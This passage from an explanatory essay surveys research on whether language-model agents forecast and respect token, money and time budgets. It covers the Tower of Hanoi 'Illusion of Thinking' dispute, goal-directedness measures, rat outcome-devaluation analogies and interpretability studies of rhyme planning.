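| 900 to 1,200 | 0.7 | Contains the true cost and is 300 wide |
| 500 to 1,600 | 0 | Contains it, but is wider than the cost itself |
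| 600 to 900 | 0 | Too low |
| "Impossible" | 0 | The run succeeded |

Models that did well at the tasks didn't always forecast their costs well. The table shows how often each model succeeded and, when it succeeded, how often its predicted range contained the true cost.

| Model | Software bugs fixed | Ranges correct | Puzzles solved | Ranges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 56.2% | 46.4% |
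| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 35.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecast quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They give the same figure for two other pairs of measures, so it is unclear exactly what it measures. The correlation is about 0.44 when calculated from the published success rates and correct ranges for the three tasks that have both. Most of this comes from Qwen3, which did badly on both measures. Without Qwen3, the correlation is −0.06, so there is no visible relation among the four stronger models, though this is based on only 12 pairs of scores.

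### Too hopeful for too long

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The weaker models were generally more optimistic.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In the database example, that would be like noticing the problem with 4 dollars left.

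Lin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every run stopped at the model's first forecast of "impossible". This would save between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem large for forecasts that usually come so late, probably in part because a single "impossible" ends the run even if the model would have changed its forecast a turn later. The savings were largest in the warehouse and software tasks and almost zero on the search questions, where runs are short. The figures don't subtract the tokens that the forecasts would use.

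Training improved one small model's forecasts of success more than its forecasts of token use. Qwen2.5 7B, released in 2024, at first correctly judged whether a puzzle run would succeed only 25.5% of the time. This was worse than guessing, apparently because the model had trouble with the answer format. Training on examples raised the figure to about 90%. The share of its ranges that contained the actual token use rose much less, from 10.5% to 47%, even after further training that rewarded good forecasts. The same model reached 57% on search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs, so 47% isn't its limit on every task. A model can also get more ranges right by making them wider. When the researchers trained it to go 1,000 tokens either side of the actual figure, more than 90% of its ranges were correct, but they were too wide to be much use on a puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens.

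The recorded runs had no cap, so the models had no reason to limit their spending. The results therefore show how well models forecast their spending, but not whether they would spend less as the money ran out. The scoring can also penalise a reasonable judgement. A model that sees the first half of a warehouse run might answer "possible" because sending goods by sea would still meet the target. That answer counts as a mistake if the agent in the recorded run then paid for air freight and missed the target. Some of the apparent optimism may come from cases like this.

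### Agents that pay for their tools

Agents can also overspend when they are given every price and a running total. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools randomly priced at 5 to 50 units per use. Given the prices and the running total, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on 32.8% of the tasks, often by repeating searches that didn't work. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, did so on 12.4%. Both models date from 2025.

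The researchers then compared ways of enforcing the budget. The simplest gives up any line of search that would go over the limit and tries another. Their own method, INTENT, makes a forecast before each purchase. A second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every tool worked. The software then divides each price by the estimated chance that the tool will give the agent what it wants, to allow for repeated attempts:

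expected cost of a step = price ÷ chance of success.

A 10-unit tool that works half the time counts as 20 units, and a 12-unit tool that works 80% of the time counts as 15. If the agent has 30 units left, the total of 35 is too high, so the software rejects the purchase and shows the agent the forecast. (A setting makes this rule stricter or looser.)

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini within budget | GPT-4.1 mini solved | GPT-5 nano within budget | GPT-5 nano solved |
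|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total shown | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Hard block | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Forecast before each purchase | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the hard block raised the share of tasks solved by 14 percentage points compared with showing the prices, and forecasting added another 19. For GPT-5 nano, the gains were 9 and 19 points. Forecasting therefore helped more than stopping overspending did. A forecast can redirect an agent before it hits a hard block, by which time it may have wasted most of its money. With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 25 of its 50 units.

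Some of this gain may not come from forecasting, because INTENT's extra models were trained on records of earlier tool use and may also have learned which tools tend to work. The software also makes the forecasts for the agent, much as a separate program tracked the spending in the best TravelPlanner system. The high scores therefore show that an agent can use a good forecast, but they don't show whether it could make one itself.

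### A clock or a count of turns

Time is harder to track than money because a model has no internal clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. A 90-word message took 36 seconds, so five of them left 60 seconds of a 240-second limit, or less after counting the model's own computing time.

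The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| What the agents knew | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Time limit, given once at the start | 4% |
| Time limit, with the seconds left shown at each turn | 32% |
| Limit of 5 to 9 messages instead of a time limit | 98% to 100% |

The time limits left the agents about as much room to talk as the turn limits did. Negotiations with only a time limit averaged nearly seven messages, and 99% of negotiations limited to five messages ended in a deal. So the agents could negotiate briefly, but they didn't adapt to a clock. The countdown hardly changed the offers they made and mainly made them more willing to accept one.

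But not knowing how many seconds were left was only part of the agents' difficulty. Reminding them at every turn to act with urgency, without giving any numbers, led to more deals than the countdown did. The agents evidently could hurry, but often didn't work out that they should. In a later test, telling them to calculate before each message how much time remained raised the deal rate from 2% to 36%, while a countdown raised it to 24%. The same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5 mini's results.

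These findings depend heavily on the model. The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in only five of ten setups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal under the clock, with or without a countdown, so its results reveal little about how well it tracks time. GPT-5 spent about 1,800 tokens of reasoning on each message, which left time for only two or three messages per negotiation.

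A real clock also makes the result depend on how fast a company's computers run the model. Two newer benchmarks address this with simulated clocks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) includes one that advances with each token the model writes. If 100 tokens count as a second, a model that writes 500 tokens before acting is five seconds late. *CoworkerBench* (2026) adds a fixed 30 simulated seconds for each turn, so 200 turns use 100 minutes of a working day. A long thought then takes no more simulated time than a short one, so a token clock is the better test of whether a model thinks less when time is short.

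### Asked to work for an hour

Newer models differ widely in how well they control their working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent tried every task with three periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock.

| Model (2026) | Within 5% of the requested time | Stopped earlier | Stopped later | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
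|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. Astra came much closer to the requested time, but didn't always use it. Across the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it went to sleep after apparently finishing 14 times and rechecked earlier work 74 times.

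The requested time wasn't a hard limit, and the instruction to work for the full period encouraged agents to continue up to the end. If the requested time had been a deadline with 5% leeway, Sol would have missed it more often than Fable 5.1, even though Sol followed the request better. A fair deadline test would give the agent up to an hour to produce the best result it can and let it finish early.

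The agents seem to work out the time from clues in the record of their work. When asked afterwards how long a task had taken, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.07. That factor rose to 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues. The lack of such clues may also explain why the negotiating agents, which had no clock, did so badly.

Before starting a task, all three models usually overestimated how long they would take. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable 5.1's 63%. Lin and colleagues found instead that models were too optimistic. But they tested older models, measured tokens and other resources rather than running time, and asked for forecasts partway through the task, so it isn't clear that newer models have become more cautious about their budgets.

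### When the answer is longer than the cap

In ISA-Bench, many answers reached the token cap before the model had written a program. A dispute over a study by Apple researchers centred on whether something similar had happened there. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet increasingly large puzzles, with a cap of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the researchers concluded that the models lack general problem-solving skills.

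The best-known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk can rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes

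2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The models had to write out every move, and each one takes about ten tokens. The last two columns of the table show the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect answer at 99% per move | Perfect answer at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
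| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Almost 0 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A complete answer for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, but one for 13 doesn't, even if the model does no other thinking.

### The objections and Apple's replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. It argued that the test failed to separate reasoning from writing out a long answer. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the moves would take about 330,000.

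Lawsen also found a mistake in another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the test included larger groups and counted every answer for them as a failure. These tasks were infeasible, like the impossible trip budgets in TREK, but models got no credit for recognising that.

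Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. The models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, when the answer needs only a few thousand tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. In the river crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers also objected to letting models write a program, because the standard program for Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data and a model can reproduce it without working anything out.

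Lawsen also changed his position. He had first assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have exhausted the cap at about seven disks. In the corrected version of his reply, he accepts that the collapse comes well before the cap and suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That would be another failure to forecast a token budget, but it doesn't explain why a model would make a wrong move at move 40.

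### Which claims survived

Later tests support Apple's claim that the cap didn't cause the collapse. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks and also concluded that tokens weren't the main problem.

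When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings, their results contradicted the broad claim about these puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The boat's capacity is a hard limit, and a boat for three can take at most five pairs across. For this model, a tight limit made the puzzle much harder than a large number of passengers did.

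It's less clear that the Tower of Hanoi collapse shows an inability to plan. The puzzle requires very little search once the player knows the method, but the chance of making at least one mistake rises quickly as disks are added. In the table, a model with a constant 1% error rate per move solves 73% of puzzles with five disks and 8% with eight. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar sudden drops on nine kinds of puzzle with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They treat these drops as a sign of pattern matching, but a constant error rate can also produce them.

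Slips at a constant rate don't fully explain the errors, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which suggests they had trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that better error correction can overcome this trouble. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to a model produced just one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes. If *p* is the chance that a vote is right and *k* is the required lead, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

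*pᵏ* ÷ (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The chance of getting all million moves right is then about 99%. Small models that didn't write out their reasoning were good enough. They also worked out the position of the disks after each move, which the software passed on to the next call. But the researchers had divided the task into single moves in advance, so the result shows that reliable execution is possible, not that the models can plan a million moves ahead.

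Recording where each answer goes wrong helps show whether an output cap caused the failure. If an answer to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle is correct for 900 moves and then stops at the cap, the model ran out of tokens. If move 40 is illegal, a higher cap alone is unlikely to fix the answer.

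## What does keeping within a limit show about pursuing a goal?

Suppose a model plans the trip from the earlier example for 430 dollars on a budget of 450. This result could support three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can produce an answer within the limit | A checked answer, and repeated attempts to show how often it succeeds |
| It found the answer by working towards the goal | Versions with a different limit or goal, to see whether the answer changes to match |
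| It will use this ability without a prompt | Tasks where the ability would help but nobody mentions it |

One of these claims can be true of a model when the others aren't. Claude Opus 4.5 had stopped looking for a faster program but found one after Hume told it what cycle count was possible, so it had an ability that it didn't use unprompted. Similarly, the stronger models in *BAGEN* often completed their tasks without being able to forecast what resources they would use.

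### Actions and habits in rats

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because it always presses when it sees the lever. To find out which, researchers make the food unattractive and check whether the rat presses less, a test called outcome devaluation.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early outcome devaluation experiment by Adams and Dickinson from 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then fed some of the rats pellets and gave them an injection that made them ill, while other rats got the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed it less.

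During this final test, the lever delivered no pellets. If it had, the rats could have gradually learned from the unpleasant taste to stop pressing. Without pellets, the drop in pressing has to come from the rats already knowing that the lever produces pellets and that they no longer want them. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) contrasts this with a habit, in which the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat.

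The same action can be a habit or goal-directed, depending on the training. Bouton reports that pressing can become a habit after about 360 rewarded presses with one training method, but was still goal-directed after about 1,054 with another. In some of these experiments, rats formed a habit if they could earn a pellet every time a tone sounded, but not if they could earn one only half the times it sounded.

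A rat that keeps pressing isn't always acting out of habit, though. It may not have fully learned that it now dislikes the sugar. After a single illness, Balleine and colleagues often found that rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar again and discovered that they disliked it. In one experiment, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The illness alone reduced the second action but not the first. In a follow-up, rats that tasted the sugar again also performed the first action less.

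People can also miss a change in what a reward is worth. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to press keys for two rewards, then told them that one of the rewards would now lose them money. Most students pressed much less for that reward. The 36 who changed least tended to rate it as more pleasant than the others did, and the researchers found signs that some had misunderstood the instructions. Those students may still have been pursuing what they thought was a reward.

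### The same test with a budget

We can build a similar test for a language model. Suppose a model has a budget of 645 dollars and plans the trip with the night flight, which costs 470. The plan also includes a free walking tour on the first full day. We then change only the budget and ask for a new plan.

| New budget | Correct response | Solver that always takes the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
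| 500 | Keep the plan, which still fits | Keeps the plan |
| 450 | Take the morning flight and one hotel night fewer, but keep the tour | Keeps the plan, which is 20 over budget |
| 425 | Say that no trip fits | Keeps the plan, which is 45 over budget |

The plan should change only where the new limit requires it. A model that rewrites the whole trip whenever a number changes would fail at 500 dollars, even if its new trip was affordable. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) has a comparable control. Before one test, the researchers fed each mouse the flavour it had been pressing for, and before another they fed it a different flavour. Briefly trained mice pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating the other one, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

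A model that has only learned to choose cheaper items when money is short also fails with the budget of 450, because the affordable trip has the more expensive flight.

The animal experiments suggest two precautions. During the test, the booking software shouldn't reject trips that go over budget, because rejections would let the model find a valid trip by trial and error. Afterwards, we should ask the model what the budget was. If it answers 645, it may not have noticed that the budget changed, and its plan is weak evidence of whether it can plan.

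This is only an analogy. Devaluation changes how much an animal wants a result, while a lower budget changes which plans achieve the result. A rat also forms its habit by repeating one action in one place, while a model's habits come from training on a very wide range of text and tasks. Still, the ability that both tests are meant to detect seems related to planning. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) links resistance to habits with "model-based" learning, in which people choose actions using a mental model of where those actions lead.

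### Studies that come close

Wu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4 is the closest to this test because they changed only the budget. The model almost never bought the research tool, even when it needed it and could afford it. That looks more like a habit of spending little than a response to the budget.

Two other studies change the goal or the outcome instead of the limit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, move through a grid one square at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

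The model usually, but not always, ignored the key when it no longer mattered. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The detours rarely kept it from the goal, which it reached in 98.9% of these runs, because it had up to 30 moves. If the limit had been the length of the shortest route, every detour would have caused a failure.

The researchers also tested whether the model behaved the same when they changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They rotated and mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

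In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) varied the value of success. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and ranked the outcomes by each model's preferences. The preferences were consistent enough to predict about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

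| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Language models judged the texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The models being tested could clearly write better when told to, so they weren't already doing their best. But their writing wasn't measurably better when the outcome was one they had ranked higher.

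This is good evidence that the stated preferences didn't act as goals in these tasks, but weaker evidence about whether the models had any goal. A professional translator may do equally careful work for a charity they admire and one they don't, because their goal is a good translation. The models may also have given little weight to an imaginary sponsor, though the harmful outcomes did affect their work.

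### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can pursue a goal and still fail because it lacks a skill. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well models did on a whole task with how well they should have done, given their skill at each part:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result).

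A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model can therefore score 1 with a poor result, if that result was the best its skills allowed.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the height. Averaging *n* readings reduces the typical error to

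10% ÷ √*n*.

Suppose two blocks are 9.0 and 8.5 centimetres high. If the model measures each block once, it will put them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. If it measures each block nine times, this falls to about 11%.

The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. In an invented example, random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 17, and the model's average 16.5. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random towers divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

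Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in March and April 2025. Each model attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

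Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have made full use of their skills. Both also scored very high on a task that required carrying out a building plan despite interruptions and random errors, though neither did it perfectly. GPT-4o was almost perfect when it only had to follow a building plan, but did no better than the others when it also had to devise the plan, so its goal-directedness was lower.

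Worse performance in longer conversations explains little of the gap, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the parts one by one in a single conversation than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below the prediction.

The gap could also come from poor planning, if a model doesn't realise that better measurements would give a better tower. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring each block many times.

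These results come from older models and only one kind of task, and they exclude reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. But the results show why a model can stay within a resource limit and still fail in this way. With a cap of 20 measurements, a model that measured each of five blocks once would comply easily, whatever tower it built. Staying under the cap is therefore evidence of pursuing a goal only if the model also achieves a result that requires using most of what the cap allows.

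### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", a line that had to rhyme and make sense. Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

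Researchers found that the network showed activity linked to words that rhyme with "it" right at the start of the second line. They then suppressed parts of this activity to see whether it affected the ending. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the activity for the rhyme, and in "habit", which also rhymes, when they suppressed only the activity for "rabbit".

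The interference matters because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found this in three families of open models. At the end of the first line, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity of many models, and more clearly in larger ones. But changing that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept referring back to the last word of the first line as they wrote.

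*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. Forward planning means representing the rhyme in advance, and backward planning means choosing earlier words that lead up to it, such as "starving" before "rabbit". The paper reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether changing the intended rhyme also changes the words before it. Changing the rhyme affected those words more than ordinary random variation did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

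*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no advance planning of rhymes in small open models. Across 8,640 lines, interventions at the line break never redirected the rhyme, but the same interventions just before the rhyming word did. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it, and suggests that planning begins somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

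A size threshold would explain much of the disagreement, but not the signs of planning in models with about 1 billion parameters. The studies also use different tests, and finding no effect at the line break doesn't rule out a plan that the model forms later in the line or stores elsewhere.

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in their grid experiment by training a small program to predict GPT-OSS-20B's moves from its internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the program correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction.

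The researchers also reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched this map. A model can therefore miss its goal while still pursuing it, because it has misjudged the situation. However, changing the activity at single layers didn't change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model used the map or the plans they found.

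None of these experiments involved a budget. In a similar test, researchers could look for internal activity that tracks the money left, then change that activity while keeping the written budget the same. If the model switched from the night flight to the morning flight when this activity indicated 450 dollars instead of 645, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the limit to choose.

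### Is pattern matching the opposite of planning?

A learned pattern can itself be a way of planning, so planning and pattern matching are not always competing explanations. Many travel guides advise adding up the hotel and transport costs before choosing a flight. A model could learn this procedure from them and apply it to any trip. It would then be following a familiar pattern while also working out the consequences of choosing each flight.

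Studdiford and Lupyan go further and argue that pattern matching is how neural networks, including the human brain, solve problems in general, and that it is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism". On this view, the details of a problem naturally affect the answer. For example, some people who know the rule for even numbers still say that 798 is "less even" than 400.

The human volunteers' mistakes don't seem to come from carelessness. When another 70 people saw some questions twice, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. The researchers also changed the activity of individual units inside language models. Some units responded to a question's abstract structure and others to its particular content, and the units that responded to content contributed more to making the models' answers resemble people's.

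This explanation accounts for models' human-like mistakes better than it accounts for the best models' success. The models that scored higher than people, such as DeepSeek R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), gave less human-like answers. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that inconsistent answers don't prove pattern matching, since someone can understand a rule and still fail to apply it.

Chang and colleagues use "pattern matching" narrowly, to mean swapping fragments that have led to the same results before. If the term covered every way a network can solve a problem, it couldn't be used to predict any failures. One prediction from their narrower definition is that networks should become gradually more reliable as more evidence supports a swap. In their experiments, networks learned to answer new questions sooner when more of the training examples showed that two fragments were interchangeable,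 and a single example was often not enough.

The account also predicts trouble when one part of a problem affects the answer in more than one way. In our trip, for example, the choice of flight affects both the fare and the number of hotel nights.

On artificial tasks of this kind, the networks did not form a single internal representation of the intermediate result, and their accuracy fell. Training them to write out intermediate steps reduced the number of examples they needed, but it didn't fully solve the problem unless the training data covered nearly every combination.

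A commercial model may still succeed on the trip. Chang and colleagues used small networks and random rules, deliberately leaving out regularities like those in arithmetic. A model that can add and multiply can work out the cost of a trip unlike any it has seen, and the researchers recognise that pattern matching is not the only way to generalise.

The narrower definition suggests how to make the budget test harder. If a model correctly handles the fare and the hotel nights, we could add a late-night taxi that only the night flight requires, or a discount for guests who stay three nights. The choice of flight would then affect the total in three or four ways, and we could see whether the model still finds the affordable trip.
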